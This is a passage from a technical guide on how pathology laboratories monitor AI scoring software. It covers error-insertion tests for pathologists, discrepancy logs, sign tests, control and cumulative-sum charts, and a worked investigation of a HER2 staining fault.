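The second test directly measures how often pathologists catch errors. The laboratory takes archived slides with well-established scores, attaches a wrong AI score to each and places them among the pathologist's ordinary cases. If pathologists reject 30 of 40 wrong scores, they catch 75% (plausible range about 60% to 86%). Some archived slides should carry correct scores, because otherwise a pathologist who rejects every score would get a perfect result.

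The wrong scores need to resemble mistakes the software makes. If someone changes a Ki-67 score from 10% to 60% but leaves the overlay alone, the pathologist may notice that the number and the colours do not match. It is better to use the software's own past errors with their overlays, such as a region where it counted debris as nuclei. AIM-NASH's one-point tolerance means the errors would have to be at least two points, which limits a ballooning test to slides where the software gave 0 instead of 2, or 2 instead of 0.

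Reviewers who meet errors as often as in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues may become suspicious and check more carefully, which would make routine review look better than it is. Inserting only one wrong score per 100 cases avoids this, but the laboratory would need 4,000 cases to test 40 errors. A small department could take years to get a useful result, and by then it may be using a different version of the software.

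When a laboratory tests pathologists with deliberately wrong AI scores, the main danger is that a wrong score is released as a real result. The laboratory should not put these scores on current patients' slides and rely on pathologists to catch them, because the test is meant to find out whether they will. Test cases should use archived slides under invented patient identities, and the computer system should block their release whatever the pathologist decides. The block has to cover every system that receives the laboratory's results, including hospital records, billing and trial databases.

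A separate test system would be safer, but pathologists would know they were being tested and would probably concentrate harder. The share of errors they catch in the test is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share they catch in routine work.

Inserted test cases also deceive the staff and take time from real patients. The laboratory should tell pathologists in advance that these cases will appear, without saying when, and explain who will see the results. If managers discipline someone over a few missed cases, pathologists will have a reason to override any score that looks slightly doubtful, and they will change more correct scores to wrong ones. Forty cases spread across ten pathologists are enough to judge the department's review, but four each are too few to judge any individual's.

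## Logging disagreements and detecting systematic ones

A discrepancy log can compare the AI score with the pathologist's score in every case that has both, whereas blind re-reads and inserted test cases can cover only a small part of a laboratory's work. The log can show whether discrepancies are becoming more common, are mostly in one direction or cluster in one kind of case.

### What counts as a discrepancy

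For each case, the log should record the signed difference (the AI score minus the pathologist's score). Entries such as "differs by one grade" would not show whether the software tends to score too high.

The threshold for flagging a difference depends on the type of score. Two careful people rarely produce the same percentage, so percentages need a tolerance, which the laboratory can base on how much its own pathologists differ. If two of them typically differ by eight points on the same slide, a five-point difference from the software is unremarkable. For categories and stages, the laboratory can treat a difference of one step as minor and two or more as major. Some markers will still produce many flags. In *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation*, the AI-assisted scores, the pathologists' scores and the students' scores all agreed in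 92% of cases for the hormone receptors and 80% for HER2, but only 46% for Ki-67.

A small difference between scores can cross a treatment threshold and a large one may not, as with the PD-L1 groups in the angiosarcoma study, so differences that cross a threshold need their own class. These pairs of scores are invented.

| Score | AI | Pathologist | Difference | Could it change treatment or trial entry? |
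|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ki-67, cut-off 15% | 60% | 45% | +15 points | No |
| Ki-67, cut-off 15% | 17% | 13% | +4 points | Yes |
| HER2 | 3+ | 2+ | +1 category | Yes, because a 2+ tumour needs a gene test first |
| Liver fibrosis | 3 | 4 | −1 stage | Depends on the trial |
| Prostate biopsy | Grade group 5 | Benign | No number | Yes |

Trials set different limits on fibrosis stage. Among the trials that supplied slides for developing AIM-NASH, several admitted patients with stages 1 to 3, one admitted only stage 3, one only stage 4, and another stages 3 and 4, according to the European Medicines Agency. A laboratory serving several trials therefore has to define this class of disagreement separately for each one before the first case arrives.

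The prostate example has no numerical difference because one of the two results is not a grade. The same happens when the software scores a slide that the pathologist calls impossible to evaluate. The log needs named classes for these cases, or a calculation of average differences will omit them without any warning.

A discrepancy does not prove that the software was wrong. In the French throat-biopsy study by Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, pathologists disagreed with the AI in 32% of cases, but they were correcting an AI mistake in only about 30% of those disagreements.

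### Why the log needs every reviewed case

The log needs an entry for every reviewed case, including those where the pathologist accepted the AI-generated score, because the number of overrides alone can be misleading. For example, if pathologists override the score in 12 of 300 cases in January and 18 of 600 in June, the number of overrides rises but the rate falls from 4% to 3%.

A log of overrides also leaves out every wrong score that a pathologist accepted. Published figures from the Mayo Clinic's cell-analysis laboratory show the size of this gap. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (Seheult, Otteson and colleagues, 2025) describes software that looks for leukaemia cells remaining after treatment. The software analyses measurements of single cells in blood or bone marrow instead of slides, but technologists review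 its output much as pathologists review an AI score.

The laboratory compared the software's raw output with the final result in all 874 cases over six months. Reviewers had found leukaemia or a related cancer in 13 cases that the software had classified as negative. Senior staff also re-analysed 84 randomly chosen cases that had passed review as negative, and found one that was positive. At that rate, reviewers would miss about five cancers among the roughly 444 negative cases the laboratory expects in six months, and a log of corrections would not include them. However, one error in 84 is compatible with anything from almost no missed cancers to nearly 30.

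The two records were more informative together. The missed cancer lacked CD5, a protein that this type of leukaemia normally carries, as did five of the 13 that reviewers caught. The software had trouble with cancers that lacked CD5, and reviewers did not always catch its mistakes.

The laboratory chose a random sample of 84 from its 444 negative results so that finding no more than one error would give it about 95% confidence that at least 95% of the negative results were right. If 23 of the 444 (5.2%) were wrong, a sample of that size would contain one error or none only about 5% of the time.

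Reviewing only the disagreements does not show whether the agreed results are correct. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, an evaluation in NHS Wales, pathologists reported cases without AI and the researchers ran the software afterwards. At least two experts settled the cases where the results differed. Where the results matched, the researchers took the diagnosis as correct, so the evaluation could not detect mistakes that the pathologist and the software had both made.

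Because of anchoring, the laboratory should also keep separate counts for cases with an independent read and cases where the pathologist saw the AI score first. Otherwise the discrepancy rate would drop whenever the share of independent reads fell.

### A directional error in prostate grading

*Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* gives an example of a systematic discrepancy. Two specialists in urological pathology set the reference standard for 150 prostate biopsy slides, of which 109 contained cancer.

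| Reference grade group | Slides | AI lower | AI the same | AI higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | – | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 | 0 | 5 | 19 |
| 3 | 24 | 3 | 13 | 8 |
| 4 | 19 | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| 5 | 38 | 2 | 36 | – |
| Total | 109 | 5 | 57 | 47 |

The software disagreed with the specialists on 52 slides and graded 47 of them too high. A sign test shows whether chance could explain this. It ignores the size of each difference and counts only the direction. If high and low errors were equally likely, about 26 of the 52 would fall on each side, with a standard deviation of √52 ÷ 2, or 3.6. The result is:

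z = (47 − 26) ÷ 3.6 = 5.8

A z above 2 is unusual. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in 800 million tries. Some pairs of slides came from the same biopsy, so the 52 differences are not fully independent, but half as many differences with the same split would still give a z of 4.1.

The study's kappa values don't show the direction of disagreements. The study reports a linear weighted kappa of 0.76, which counts as substantial agreement, and 0.87 with a version that squares each difference. Both figures include the 41 benign slides, of which the software got 38 right. For the 109 cancers alone, the same calculations give 0.54 and 0.69.

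The direction of the disagreements matters to patients because men with low-grade prostate cancer can often choose active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer instead of treating it straight away. The software assigned no slide to grade group 1. It also gave grade group 5 to two benign slides, one with a fold and the other with a staining fault.

A laboratory could quickly notice an error this lopsided, but only with independent reads. This software would produce ten discrepancies in about 20 cancers, and nine out of ten would be in the same direction by chance only about 2% of the time.

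Correcting for the bias is harder than detecting it because the errors depend on the tissue. If a laboratory subtracted one from every AI grade, only 34 of the 109 would be right, compared with 57 before. The software moved 16 slides from grade group 2 to 3. In seven of them it had misread small areas of less aggressive cancer as a more aggressive pattern, and in the other nine it had misread folds, air bubbles or staining faults as aggressive cancer. Pathologists who learn that the tool overgrades could make the same blanket correction themselves, so the warning should describe the kinds of slide it gets wrong.

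### The safeguards proposed for the prostate tool

Because of this bias, *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* recommends using the software first as a second reader or for quality checks. It proposes these safeguards:

- The pathologist checks that the slide is good enough and records a grade before looking at the AI grade.
- The pathologist confirms any area marked as aggressive from the tissue itself, especially if it is small, isolated or overlaps a fold or inflammation.
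- A wide difference between the two grades leads to another look, further tests, a specialist's opinion or withholding the AI grade.
- The laboratory validates the tool on its own slides and measures the direction and size of the differences as well as overall agreement.
- The laboratory decides in advance what will trigger action, such as more missed cancers, more major overgrading, repeated image-quality failures, or worse results after a change of scanner, stain or software.

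These proposals fit the errors in the study well, but nobody has tested them. The study also did not validate a threshold for how large a difference should trigger a second look, so each laboratory must choose its own and check whether it works.

### A monthly control chart

A sign test checks whether discrepancies tend to go in one direction. A laboratory can use a control chart, a method that engineers developed for factories, to check whether discrepancies have become more common. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* explains that the chart separates common-cause variation, which is the ordinary variation in every process, from special-cause variation, which has a specific source that someone can find and remove.

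Suppose a laboratory reviews 300 cases a month and normally finds major discrepancies in 2% of them, or 6 a month. Conventional charts set the upper limit three standard deviations ("three sigma") above the expected number:

upper limit = 6 + 3 × √(300 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 6 + 3 × 2.42 = 13.3

The laboratory should investigate any month with 14 or more discrepancies. If the true rate stays at 2%, a count that high will occur by chance about once in 25 years. This limit keeps false alarms rare but makes detection slow. If the rate doubles to 4%, the laboratory has only about a one in three chance of reaching 14 in any given month.

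The same calculation gives a lower limit below zero, so the chart can never flag too few discrepancies. Yet a month with none would happen by chance only about once in 36 years. After such a month, as after a fall in the override rate, the laboratory should find out whether pathologists have stopped checking.

The limit is reliable only if the baseline is. If the 2% comes from a single month with 6 discrepancies in 300 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 4.4%. Four months with 24 discrepancies in 1,200 cases narrow that range to about 1.3% to 3%. A staged introduction is a good time to collect baseline data. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* describes one in which pathologists first worked without AI, then used it as a second reader, and only later read slides with the output available from the start. During the second-reader stage,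 a laboratory can collect pathologists' scores that the software has not influenced.

Discrepancies can also rise because the mix of patients has changed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) makes this point about clinicians who audit an automated judge of medical AI, and it applies equally to slides. Suppose discrepancies occur in 5% of borderline cases and 1% of clear ones. The expected number in a month with 75 borderline and 225 clear cases is then 6. If a new clinic starts sending difficult biopsies and the mix becomes 200 borderline and 100 clear cases, the expected number rises to 11 and the upper limit to about 21, so 14 discrepancies would be within the normal range. To make this adjustment, the laboratory needs to define "borderline" without using the discrepancies themselves, for example by the type of referral.

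### Cumulative-sum charts for slower changes

Unlike a monthly chart, a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart carries excess discrepancies forward from month to month, so several slightly bad months can add up to an alarm. In the example above, the laboratory would add each month's discrepancies to the running total and subtract 9, which is halfway between the 6 it expects at a 2% rate and the 12 it would expect at 4%. It would reset any negative total to zero and investigate when the total reached 6, a limit chosen for this example.

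| Month | Discrepancies | Monthly chart (limit 14) | Running total (limit 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 6 | No alarm | 0 |
| February | 10 | No alarm | 1 |
| March | 11 | No alarm | 3 |
| April | 10 | No alarm | 4 |
| May | 12 | No alarm | 7, alarm |

Cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts are often used to monitor surgeons' results. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes a version that updates after every case, so a laboratory using it does not have to wait for the end of the month. Each event adds ln(θ₁ ÷ θ₀) to the total and each case without one adds ln((1 − θ₁) ÷ (1 − θ₀)), where θ₀ is the normal rate and θ₁ is the rate the user wants to detect. If the normal discrepancy rate is 2% and the laboratory wants to detect a rate of 4%, each discrepancy adds 0.69 and each agreement subtracts 0.02, so about 34 agreements cancel out one discrepancy.

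The limit should balance false alarms against speed of detection. The usual measure is the average run length, which is the average wait before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. Assuming independent cases, the average run lengths for the two monthly charts above are roughly as follows.

| True discrepancy rate | Monthly chart | Cumulative-sum chart |
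|---|---|---|
| 2% (any alarm is false) | 25 years | 36 years |
| 3% | 14 months | 9 months |
| 4% | 3.2 months | 2.6 months |

The cumulative chart is better in every row, and its speed advantage is greatest for the smaller rise. It is a little harder to explain, and the laboratory must reset its total to zero after each investigation. A laboratory that can manage only one chart should probably choose this one.

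*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* suggests running such charts on cases chosen at random for a clinician to audit. Unlike charts of overrides, these do not depend on the original reviewers noticing errors.

### Small laboratories, rare grades and false alarms

A laboratory with 50 cases a month expects one major discrepancy a month at a 2% rate, and the upper limit on its chart is just under 4. The laboratory will have a false alarm about once in five years and take seven months on average to notice that the rate has doubled. A longer charting period would reduce the false alarms but would not shorten the wait. With only about 12 discrepancies a year, it makes more sense to have a second pathologist look at each one and to keep the chart as a backup. Small laboratories can also pool their results if they use the same software version, scanner model and definition of a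 discrepancy.

Even large laboratories see too few slides of rare grades to estimate the software's error rate precisely. The prostate software overgraded all four of the grade group 1 slides, but that result is compatible with a true overgrading rate as low as 40%. Waiting for more cases could take years, so the laboratory should pull old slides of that grade from its archive and run the software on them. It must keep these extra cases out of the overall discrepancy rate, because they would make rare grades look more common than they are.

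The more charts a laboratory monitors, the more false alarms it will get. Each chart in the example has a 0.3% chance of a false alarm each month, so a laboratory with one chart for each of 40 combinations of score and scanner has about a 12% chance of at least one false alarm each month, or one or two a year. Staff who investigate several alarms and find nothing may stop taking them seriously. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a simulation in radiology, gives this "alert fatigue" as a reason to prefer methods that raise few, clear alarms.

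To keep the number of charts small, the laboratory can choose a few in advance, such as one for threshold-crossing discrepancies in each score, and set formal limits for those. It can examine everything else when a value on one of these charts crosses a limit. It should count threshold-crossing and major discrepancies separately, because small differences near a cut-off are common and could hide a rise in large ones.

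### Breaking the results down

A laboratory's total number of discrepancies can look normal even when one part of the laboratory has a problem. In a hypothetical month, for example, a laboratory has 12 major discrepancies, which is below its limit of 14.

| Scanner | Cases | Expected at 2% | Number that triggers an alarm | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| B | 100 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
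| C | 50 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| All | 300 | 6 | 14 | 12 |

Scanner C has eight times the expected number, but the low counts from the other two scanners obscure this in the total. Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, compared monitoring each site separately with monitoring the combined results. They used several simulated hospitals and software that predicts from breast scans whether a cancer will respond to treatment. Every site-by-site method detected changes better, but the improvement in a combined measure of missed changes and false alarms was only 1.4% to 10.3%. The changes were also simulated, so the benefit in a working laboratory could be larger or smaller.

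If the stored record includes the details of each run, the laboratory can make the same table for other groups.

| Group | Pattern to look for | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | The rate rises on one machine only | That machine may handle different specimens |
| Stain batch | The rate changes on every scanner when a new batch comes into use | Each batch may cover too few cases |
| Software version | The rate or direction changes on the day of an update | Staff may have changed something else that day |
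| Tissue type | The rate is high for one organ, or for surgical specimens but not biopsies | Pathologists may also disagree more about that tissue |
| Pathologist | One person's differences lean the opposite way from their colleagues' | Specialists may receive harder cases |

These groups overlap. If scanner C handles all the large surgical specimens, the tissue could be causing the disagreements instead of the scanner. The simplest check is to compare the three scanners on biopsies alone. If scanner C still has an unusual pattern of disagreements, the specimens are not the explanation. A laboratory that changes its scanner, stain and software at the same time cannot separate their effects this way, so it should space the changes out where it can.

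A new software version needs its own baseline. If the old version scored slightly high and the new one scores slightly low, the number of discrepancies could stay the same, and only the signed differences would reveal the change.

Breakdowns by pathologist need the most care. At a 2% rate, someone who reviews 30 cases a month will have about seven major discrepancies a year, so a monthly figure for one person is almost meaningless. The direction of the discrepancies can be more useful. If a pathologist scored lower than the AI in nine of ten discrepancies, while colleagues' discrepancies split evenly between higher and lower, that pathologist probably tends to score lower than colleagues do. This is a reason for colleagues to review the slides together, but it doesn't establish an error by the pathologist, who could be right.

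### The AIM-NASH monitoring plan

PathAI's monitoring plan for AIM-NASH tracks one-point and two-point differences from consensus scores, adds cases from rare grades and calls for investigating significant shifts. According to the European Medicines Agency, the plan also aims to detect changes in the patient population whose biopsies the tool scores.

PathAI will obtain cases through agreements with drug companies. The cases will include biopsies from before and after treatment and cover every grade and stage. PathAI will also use the results to consider whether the tool's balance of benefit and risk, its design or its permitted use should change.

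The plan's main strength is that it compares AI scores with a consensus, so discrepancy rates can't fall just because reviewing pathologists have become less careful. The extra cases provide data that routine monitoring would take years to collect.

The agency's description does not define how large a shift must be to count as significant. If 20% of scores normally differ by one point, a three-sigma chart would raise an alarm at 81 discrepancies (27%) in a batch of 300 cases. A company could reasonably choose a lower limit for a drug trial, where a one-point difference can determine whether a patient takes part. PathAI would also need a new baseline, because the 15–22% rate in its main study came from comparing the tool with the reviewing pathologist rather than with a consensus.

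One-point and two-point rates also don't measure the direction of disagreement. Suppose 60 of 300 fibrosis stages differ from the consensus by one, with 30 too high and 30 too low. If a later batch of 300 has 55 too high and 5 too low, the rate is still 20%, but a sign test detects the upward shift (z = 6.5). The agency has noted that AIM-NASH puts more patients in stages 2 and 3 than individual pathologists do, so a sign test at each stage would be worth adding.

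### Monitoring in two hospital laboratories

The Mayo Clinic laboratory also checks whether new samples resemble those used to train its software. It defines drift as five or more samples on the same day that fall outside the expected range in the same direction. During the first six months, 26 of the 874 samples fell outside the range, but never five in one day. Seheult and colleagues conclude that the process was stable.

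That conclusion is weaker than it seems, because the laboratory handled only about seven samples per working day. Even if the share of unusual samples had risen from 3% to 15%, five would occur on the same day only about once in three years. A cumulative-sum chart would have been far more sensitive to such a rise. The individual alerts were still useful. Most were for patients whose samples had far more leukaemia cells than the training samples, and most of the rest were for patients with other blood cancers, so each alert gave the reviewer reason to be more careful with that case.

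*A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* (Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Geneva University Hospitals uses to look for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* on about 100 slides a week. Staff check the tool's results on four representative slides from each scanner model every quarter and after events such as a scanner software update.

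This check takes little work and can find a fault that affects most slides, but it will often miss a rarer one. With two scanner models, staff check eight slides, and a fault that affects one slide in 20 would be absent from all eight about two-thirds of the time.

The hospital also runs automatic checks between the quarterly ones. One program looks for changes in image quality, and another tracks the distribution of the tool's scores and the ratio of positive to negative slides. These checks do not require a pathologist's score, so they can cover every slide. However, they cannot determine whether a rise in positive slides occurred because the tool started to overcall infections or because more patients were infected that month. Discrepancies between the tool's scores and pathologists' scores would help to distinguish these causes.

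Janowczyk and colleagues suggest the Westgard and Nelson rules, which many laboratories and factories already use, for deciding when a change is large enough to act on. These rules look for patterns across results as well as single results outside the three-sigma limit. One of Nelson's rules, for example, raises an alarm when nine results in a row fall on the same side of the average. Using more rules catches more problems but also causes more false alarms, so a laboratory should pick a few rather than apply them all.

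Radiology departments check more often. *State of the AI* describes a programme with daily alerts for technical failures and weekly reviews of usage, failures and changes in the data, partly using control charts. A pathology laboratory could easily copy the daily check, since detecting that a tool has stopped running requires no statistics. But in most laboratories, weekly discrepancy counts would be too small to interpret reliably.

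Janowczyk and colleagues also point out that software locked to a fixed version should not drift by itself. When its results change, the cause is usually external, such as a change in the staining, the scanner or the laboratory's data handling.

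## Investigating a systematic discrepancy and reporting it

When most disagreements lean the same way, a laboratory knows that something is wrong, but not whether the fault lies with the software, the slides or the pathologists. Reports keep going out while it investigates, so it should protect patients before it looks for the cause. A sensible order is:

1. Judge the danger to patients.
2. Restrict or suspend the tool if the danger justifies it.
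3. Preserve the slides, images, software versions and logs.
4. Establish which scores are right.
5. Find the cause and correct it.
6. Re-examine past cases and amend any wrong reports.
7. Confirm that the fix worked.

The laboratory has to report to manufacturers and regulators while it carries out these steps, because some legal deadlines start when it learns of an injury.

Suppose a laboratory scores HER2 on 200 breast cancers in March. Its pathologists record their own score before they see the AI score. The two scores normally differ in about 16 cases out of 200, with the AI score higher as often as lower. In March they differ in 30 cases, and the AI score is higher in 27 of those. The software version has not changed, but the laboratory opened a new batch of HER2 antibody on 2 March.

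### Judging the danger and limiting it

An error rate is a poor guide to how dangerous the errors are, partly because it depends on what the laboratory counts. Clinical Laboratory International describes a test of IGUANA, software that sorts bowel biopsies into normal and abnormal. IGUANA wrongly called 220 of 5,054 slides normal. These errors made up 4.4% of all slides and about 10% of abnormal slides, and they affected 7.9% of patient cases. The researchers then studied what the errors could have meant for patients, which matters more than the percentages.

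For HER2, the possible harm depends on which boundary the score crossed.

| AI score compared with the pathologist's | Cases | Possible harm if the AI score is wrong and reaches the report |
|---|---|---|
| 3+ instead of 2+ | 4 | HER2-targeted drugs without the gene test that should come first |
| 2+ instead of 1+ | 9 | An unnecessary gene test (if it is negative, the tumour is HER2-low either way) |
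| 1+ instead of 0 | 14 | Enhertu for a patient who may not qualify |

The smallest group is the most urgent, since HER2-targeted drugs can damage the heart and a 3+ score leads straight to them.

The laboratory could suspend the software completely, or only for the affected score, scanner or specimen type. Here it hides the AI score for HER2 but keeps the software running in the background to continue comparing the AI's scores with the pathologists'. Hiding the score may not be enough, because a darker stain would mislead pathologists too. Until the laboratory knows more, it orders a gene test for every new 3+ tumour as well as the 2+ ones.

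If a tool has been making pathologists more accurate, suspending it will lead them to make more mistakes, so a small shift in a score that rarely affects treatment may justify only extra checking.

Evidence can disappear quickly, so the laboratory should keep the glass slides, the original scans, the AI scores with their overlays, and the logs, and ask the supplier to hold back any software update. It should also keep what is left of both antibody batches, because without the old batch it loses the easiest way to find out whether the new one caused the discrepancy.

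### The NHS Wales gastric biopsies

The next step is adjudication, in which further pathologists decide which of two differing results is right. The NHS Wales evaluation, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, did this. Pathologists at three health boards reported stomach biopsies as usual in 2025, and Ibex software analysed the cases afterwards. Of the 982 cases, 848 contained eligible stomach tissue.

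The researchers treated matching results as correct. Where the results differed, at least two expert pathologists discussed the case and ordered extra stains if necessary. The review was unblinded, so the experts could know which finding came from the software. The table is derived from the published counts.

| Finding | Both found it | Only the pathologist found it | Only the software flagged it, and experts confirmed it | Only the software flagged it, and experts rejected it |
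|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer (including high-grade dysplasia and high-grade lymphoma) | 39 | 0 | 1 | 23 |
| Low-grade dysplasia or adenoma | 12 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Intestinal metaplasia | 86 | 5 | 7 | 11 |

Intestinal metaplasia is a change in the stomach lining that can precede cancer. The seven extra cases led to corrected diagnoses and follow-up for those patients. A pathologist had reported the extra cancer as a benign ulcer. The software's alert prompted the site's clinical lead to look again, and a further stain confirmed adenocarcinoma.

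The experts rejected most of the software's extra findings, so they were not simply deferring to it. But a reviewer who knows that software has flagged a spot and can see the heatmap over it may find it easier to see metaplasia there. Another reviewer might be reluctant to contradict a colleague. Unblinded review allows both biases, and nobody can tell from the results which was stronger. The extra stain makes the cancer diagnosis much less vulnerable to these biases, but the metaplasia cases relied more on the experts' judgement. At least five of the 13 people who wrote up the evaluation worked for Ibex.

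Routine reports are also an incomplete reference standard. The researchers had to leave six cancer cases out of the analysis of dysplasia and metaplasia because the original reports covered only the cancer.

### Errors that adjudication misses

In Wales, the software detected 40 of 40 cancers (100% sensitivity). However, a cancer that both the software and the pathologist missed would have counted as a correct negative result.

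The invented figures below show the effect for 50 cancers among 1,000 biopsies.

| What happened | Cancers | Result if experts review only disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both found the cancer | 40 | Cancer |
| Only the pathologist found it | 4 | Cancer, after review |
| Only the software found it | 3 | Cancer, after review |
| Both missed it | 3 | Benign, without review |

The software found 43 of the 50 cancers, or 86%. But the study would count only 47 cancers, so it would report a sensitivity of 43 ÷ 47, or 91%. The pathologists' reported sensitivity would also be too high, at 94% instead of 88%. In Wales, two shared misses among the 785 cases counted as correct negatives would reduce the software's sensitivity from 100% to 95%.

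Anchoring makes the distortion worse, because when the software's score leads a pathologist to make the same mistake, the two scores agree and experts don't review the case.

Blind re-reading can reveal shared errors if the laboratory mixes a random sample of agreements with the disagreements.

Rare errors are much harder to find this way. If the software and pathologist in the invented example agreed that 933 biopsies were benign, a random sample of 100 would have about a 29% chance of including any of the three missed cancers. Sampling more heavily where shared errors are likely improves that chance. The six slides behind the shared misses in the French throat-biopsy study by Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues had artefacts, tissue cut at an awkward angle, or cancer hidden under a normal surface. A laboratory could review every agreed case with such features and a random sample of the others,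 then weight the results to estimate the overall rate of shared errors.

Reviewers also need to be able to choose a diagnosis that neither the software nor the pathologist gave. One head and neck specialist in the French study rejected the software's diagnosis of low-grade dysplasia and chose high-grade dysplasia, but the slide showed invasive cancer. An adjudicator who could choose only between those two diagnoses would have been wrong either way.

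### Settling the HER2 scores

If the new antibody stained the March slides in the HER2 example too darkly, even pathologists who read them correctly would score them too high, so re-reading them would not resolve the discrepancy. The laboratory therefore cuts new sections from the stored tissue blocks for all 30 disagreements and for 40 of the 170 agreements, chosen at random, and stains them with the old antibody. Two breast pathologists score the new slides without seeing any earlier score.

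Among the 30 disagreements, the panel matched the pathologist's first score in 23 cases, the AI score in 4 and neither in 3. In 6 of those 23 cases, however, the pathologist had switched to the AI score before sign-out, so the final report contained a score that differed from the panel's.

| March cases | Total | Restained | Wrong final scores found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist and software had differed | 30 | 30 | 11 | 11 |
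| Pathologist and software had agreed | 170 | 40 | 4 | 17 |

There are probably more wrong reports among the agreements than among the disagreements. The estimate of 17 is rough (plausibly about 5 to 40), but it is high enough to justify restaining the other 130 cases. Some scores would change on any new section, so the laboratory also restains a few February cases with the old antibody to see how often this happens.

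If no old reagent remains, the laboratory can send tissue to another laboratory or rely more on gene tests. Gene tests will not help with the boundary between 0 and 1+, though, because that boundary depends on the protein stain.

### Finding the cause

*Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, a 2026 review, advises laboratories to monitor AI models after changes in scanners, staining, software or patients. Changes in the pathologists belong on this list too. The best way to separate the possible causes of a discrepancy is to change one thing at a time.

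| Test | If the scores have changed, suspect |
|---|---|
| Run the software again on stored images from before the problem | The software, its settings or the system it runs on |
| Rescan old slides and run the software on the new images | The scanner, or fading of the slides |
| Stain new sections from old blocks with the current reagents | The stain |
| Have pathologists re-read old slides without seeing their earlier scores | The pathologists |

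If all four tests give the old scores, the mix of patients may have changed.

Scanner faults can be invisible to the laboratory. In December 2018, Leica Biosystems began recalling three Aperio CS2 scanners, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Aperio CS2 CE IVD* (2019). Their cameras contained the wrong sensor. The scanners were recalled because they could produce images that affected the results of analysis algorithms, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0046-2020 Class II Terminated* (2019). A laboratory that had owned one of these scanners from the start would have had no normal results from it for comparison, so the best test would have been to rescan the same slides on another machine.

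Pathologists' scoring can drift for good or bad reasons. When HER2-low tumours became treatable in 2022, the difference between scores of 0 and 1+ began to affect treatment, and some pathologists may have started looking harder for faint staining. The software might then seem to score too low, although it had not changed. Staff turnover can have a similar effect.

In the HER2 example, the software gives the same scores on stored February images, and rescanning February slides makes almost no difference. When the laboratory restains 40 February tumours with the new antibody batch, the AI score rises in 11 and falls in 1, so the new batch is the likely cause. The control tissue on each slide had not revealed the problem because the laboratory used only a strongly positive (3+) control, which cannot score higher when the stain gets darker.

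### Correcting the cause

The laboratory stops using the new batch, gets a replacement and adds weakly stained and negative control tissue to each run. It should not lower every AI score by one category to compensate. As with the prostate software, that would make many correct scores wrong, and it would not help pathologists reading the same dark slides.

If the pathologists are the cause, the remedy is different. The College of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026), a guideline written with the Association of Directors of Anatomic and Subspecialty Pathology, suggests consensus meetings, shared criteria and slide sets for calibrating scores. Where agreement on a grade remains poor, it recommends published grading systems, often with fewer categories, that focus on the boundaries that affect treatment. Using fewer categories could help with some grades but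 not with HER2 0 and 1+, because merging them, though it would improve agreement, would hide a distinction that doctors use when choosing drugs.

### What the 2026 guideline recommends on case review

The guideline covers the review of pathologists' diagnoses in general. Based on moderate-certainty evidence, it strongly recommends that pathologists have procedures for reviewing cases to detect disagreements and possible errors, and that they review cases in time to benefit patients. Its four good practice statements cover documenting the procedures, monitoring their results, acting on poor agreement and choosing grading criteria.

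None of the guideline's six statements mentions AI. The panel asked whether AI increases or decreases the reduction in errors, but it made no separate recommendation on this. In the methods supplement, Dintzis, Raab and colleagues (2026) list 52 studies behind the first recommendation and 35 behind the second, most of them retrospective. The literature search ended in October 2024. The guideline is therefore good support for having a review procedure, but weak support for any particular way of reviewing AI scores.

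Its definition of "timely" is the most useful part for an investigation. A review is timely if the pathologist completes it and makes any necessary correction to the diagnosis before the patient's treatment begins. The College of American Pathologists prefers review before sign-out, by an independent reviewer with at least as much expertise as the first pathologist. A laboratory that discovers a fault after a month of signed reports can no longer review those cases before sign-out, but it can review them in order of urgency. The HER2 laboratory should start with patients scored 3+ who are about to receive a first dose, then review those already on treatment, and finally those with no drug decision pending.

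Dintzis and colleagues note that reviews can also create extra work, delay reports and cause tension between colleagues, and they warn that time pressure can make a review superficial. People will probably answer less honestly if investigators start by asking who made the mistakes instead of looking at the slides.

### Re-examining past cases and amending reports

The laboratory should review cases from 2 March, when the new antibody came into use, and check a sample of cases from late February in case the problem began earlier. The review must also include cases where no one used the AI score, because the dark stain affected human scores too.

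By the end, the HER2 laboratory has restained all 200 March cases and found 25 wrong final scores, 23 of them too high.

| Reported | Corrected | Patients | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3+ | 2+ | 3 | A gene test is needed. Two are negative, so those patients do not qualify for the drugs they would have received. |
| 2+ | 1+ | 8 | All eight had negative gene tests, so they count as HER2-low either way. |
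| 1+ | 0 | 12 | Patients considered for Enhertu may no longer qualify, unless some membranes still show staining. |
| Too low | One category higher | 2 | The doctor should reconsider which drugs are open to the patient. |

A wrong report needs an amended one even if treatment stays the same, because a later doctor may rely on it. In the US, the CLIA regulations require the laboratory to tell the doctor who ordered the test promptly, issue a corrected report and keep copies of both versions. An amended report in this case could read:

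"AMENDED REPORT. HER2: 2+, previously reported as 3+. A staining fault made the original slide too dark. Dr A. Reed scored a new section and has requested a gene test. Dr Reed telephoned Dr B. Cole about this change on 14 April."

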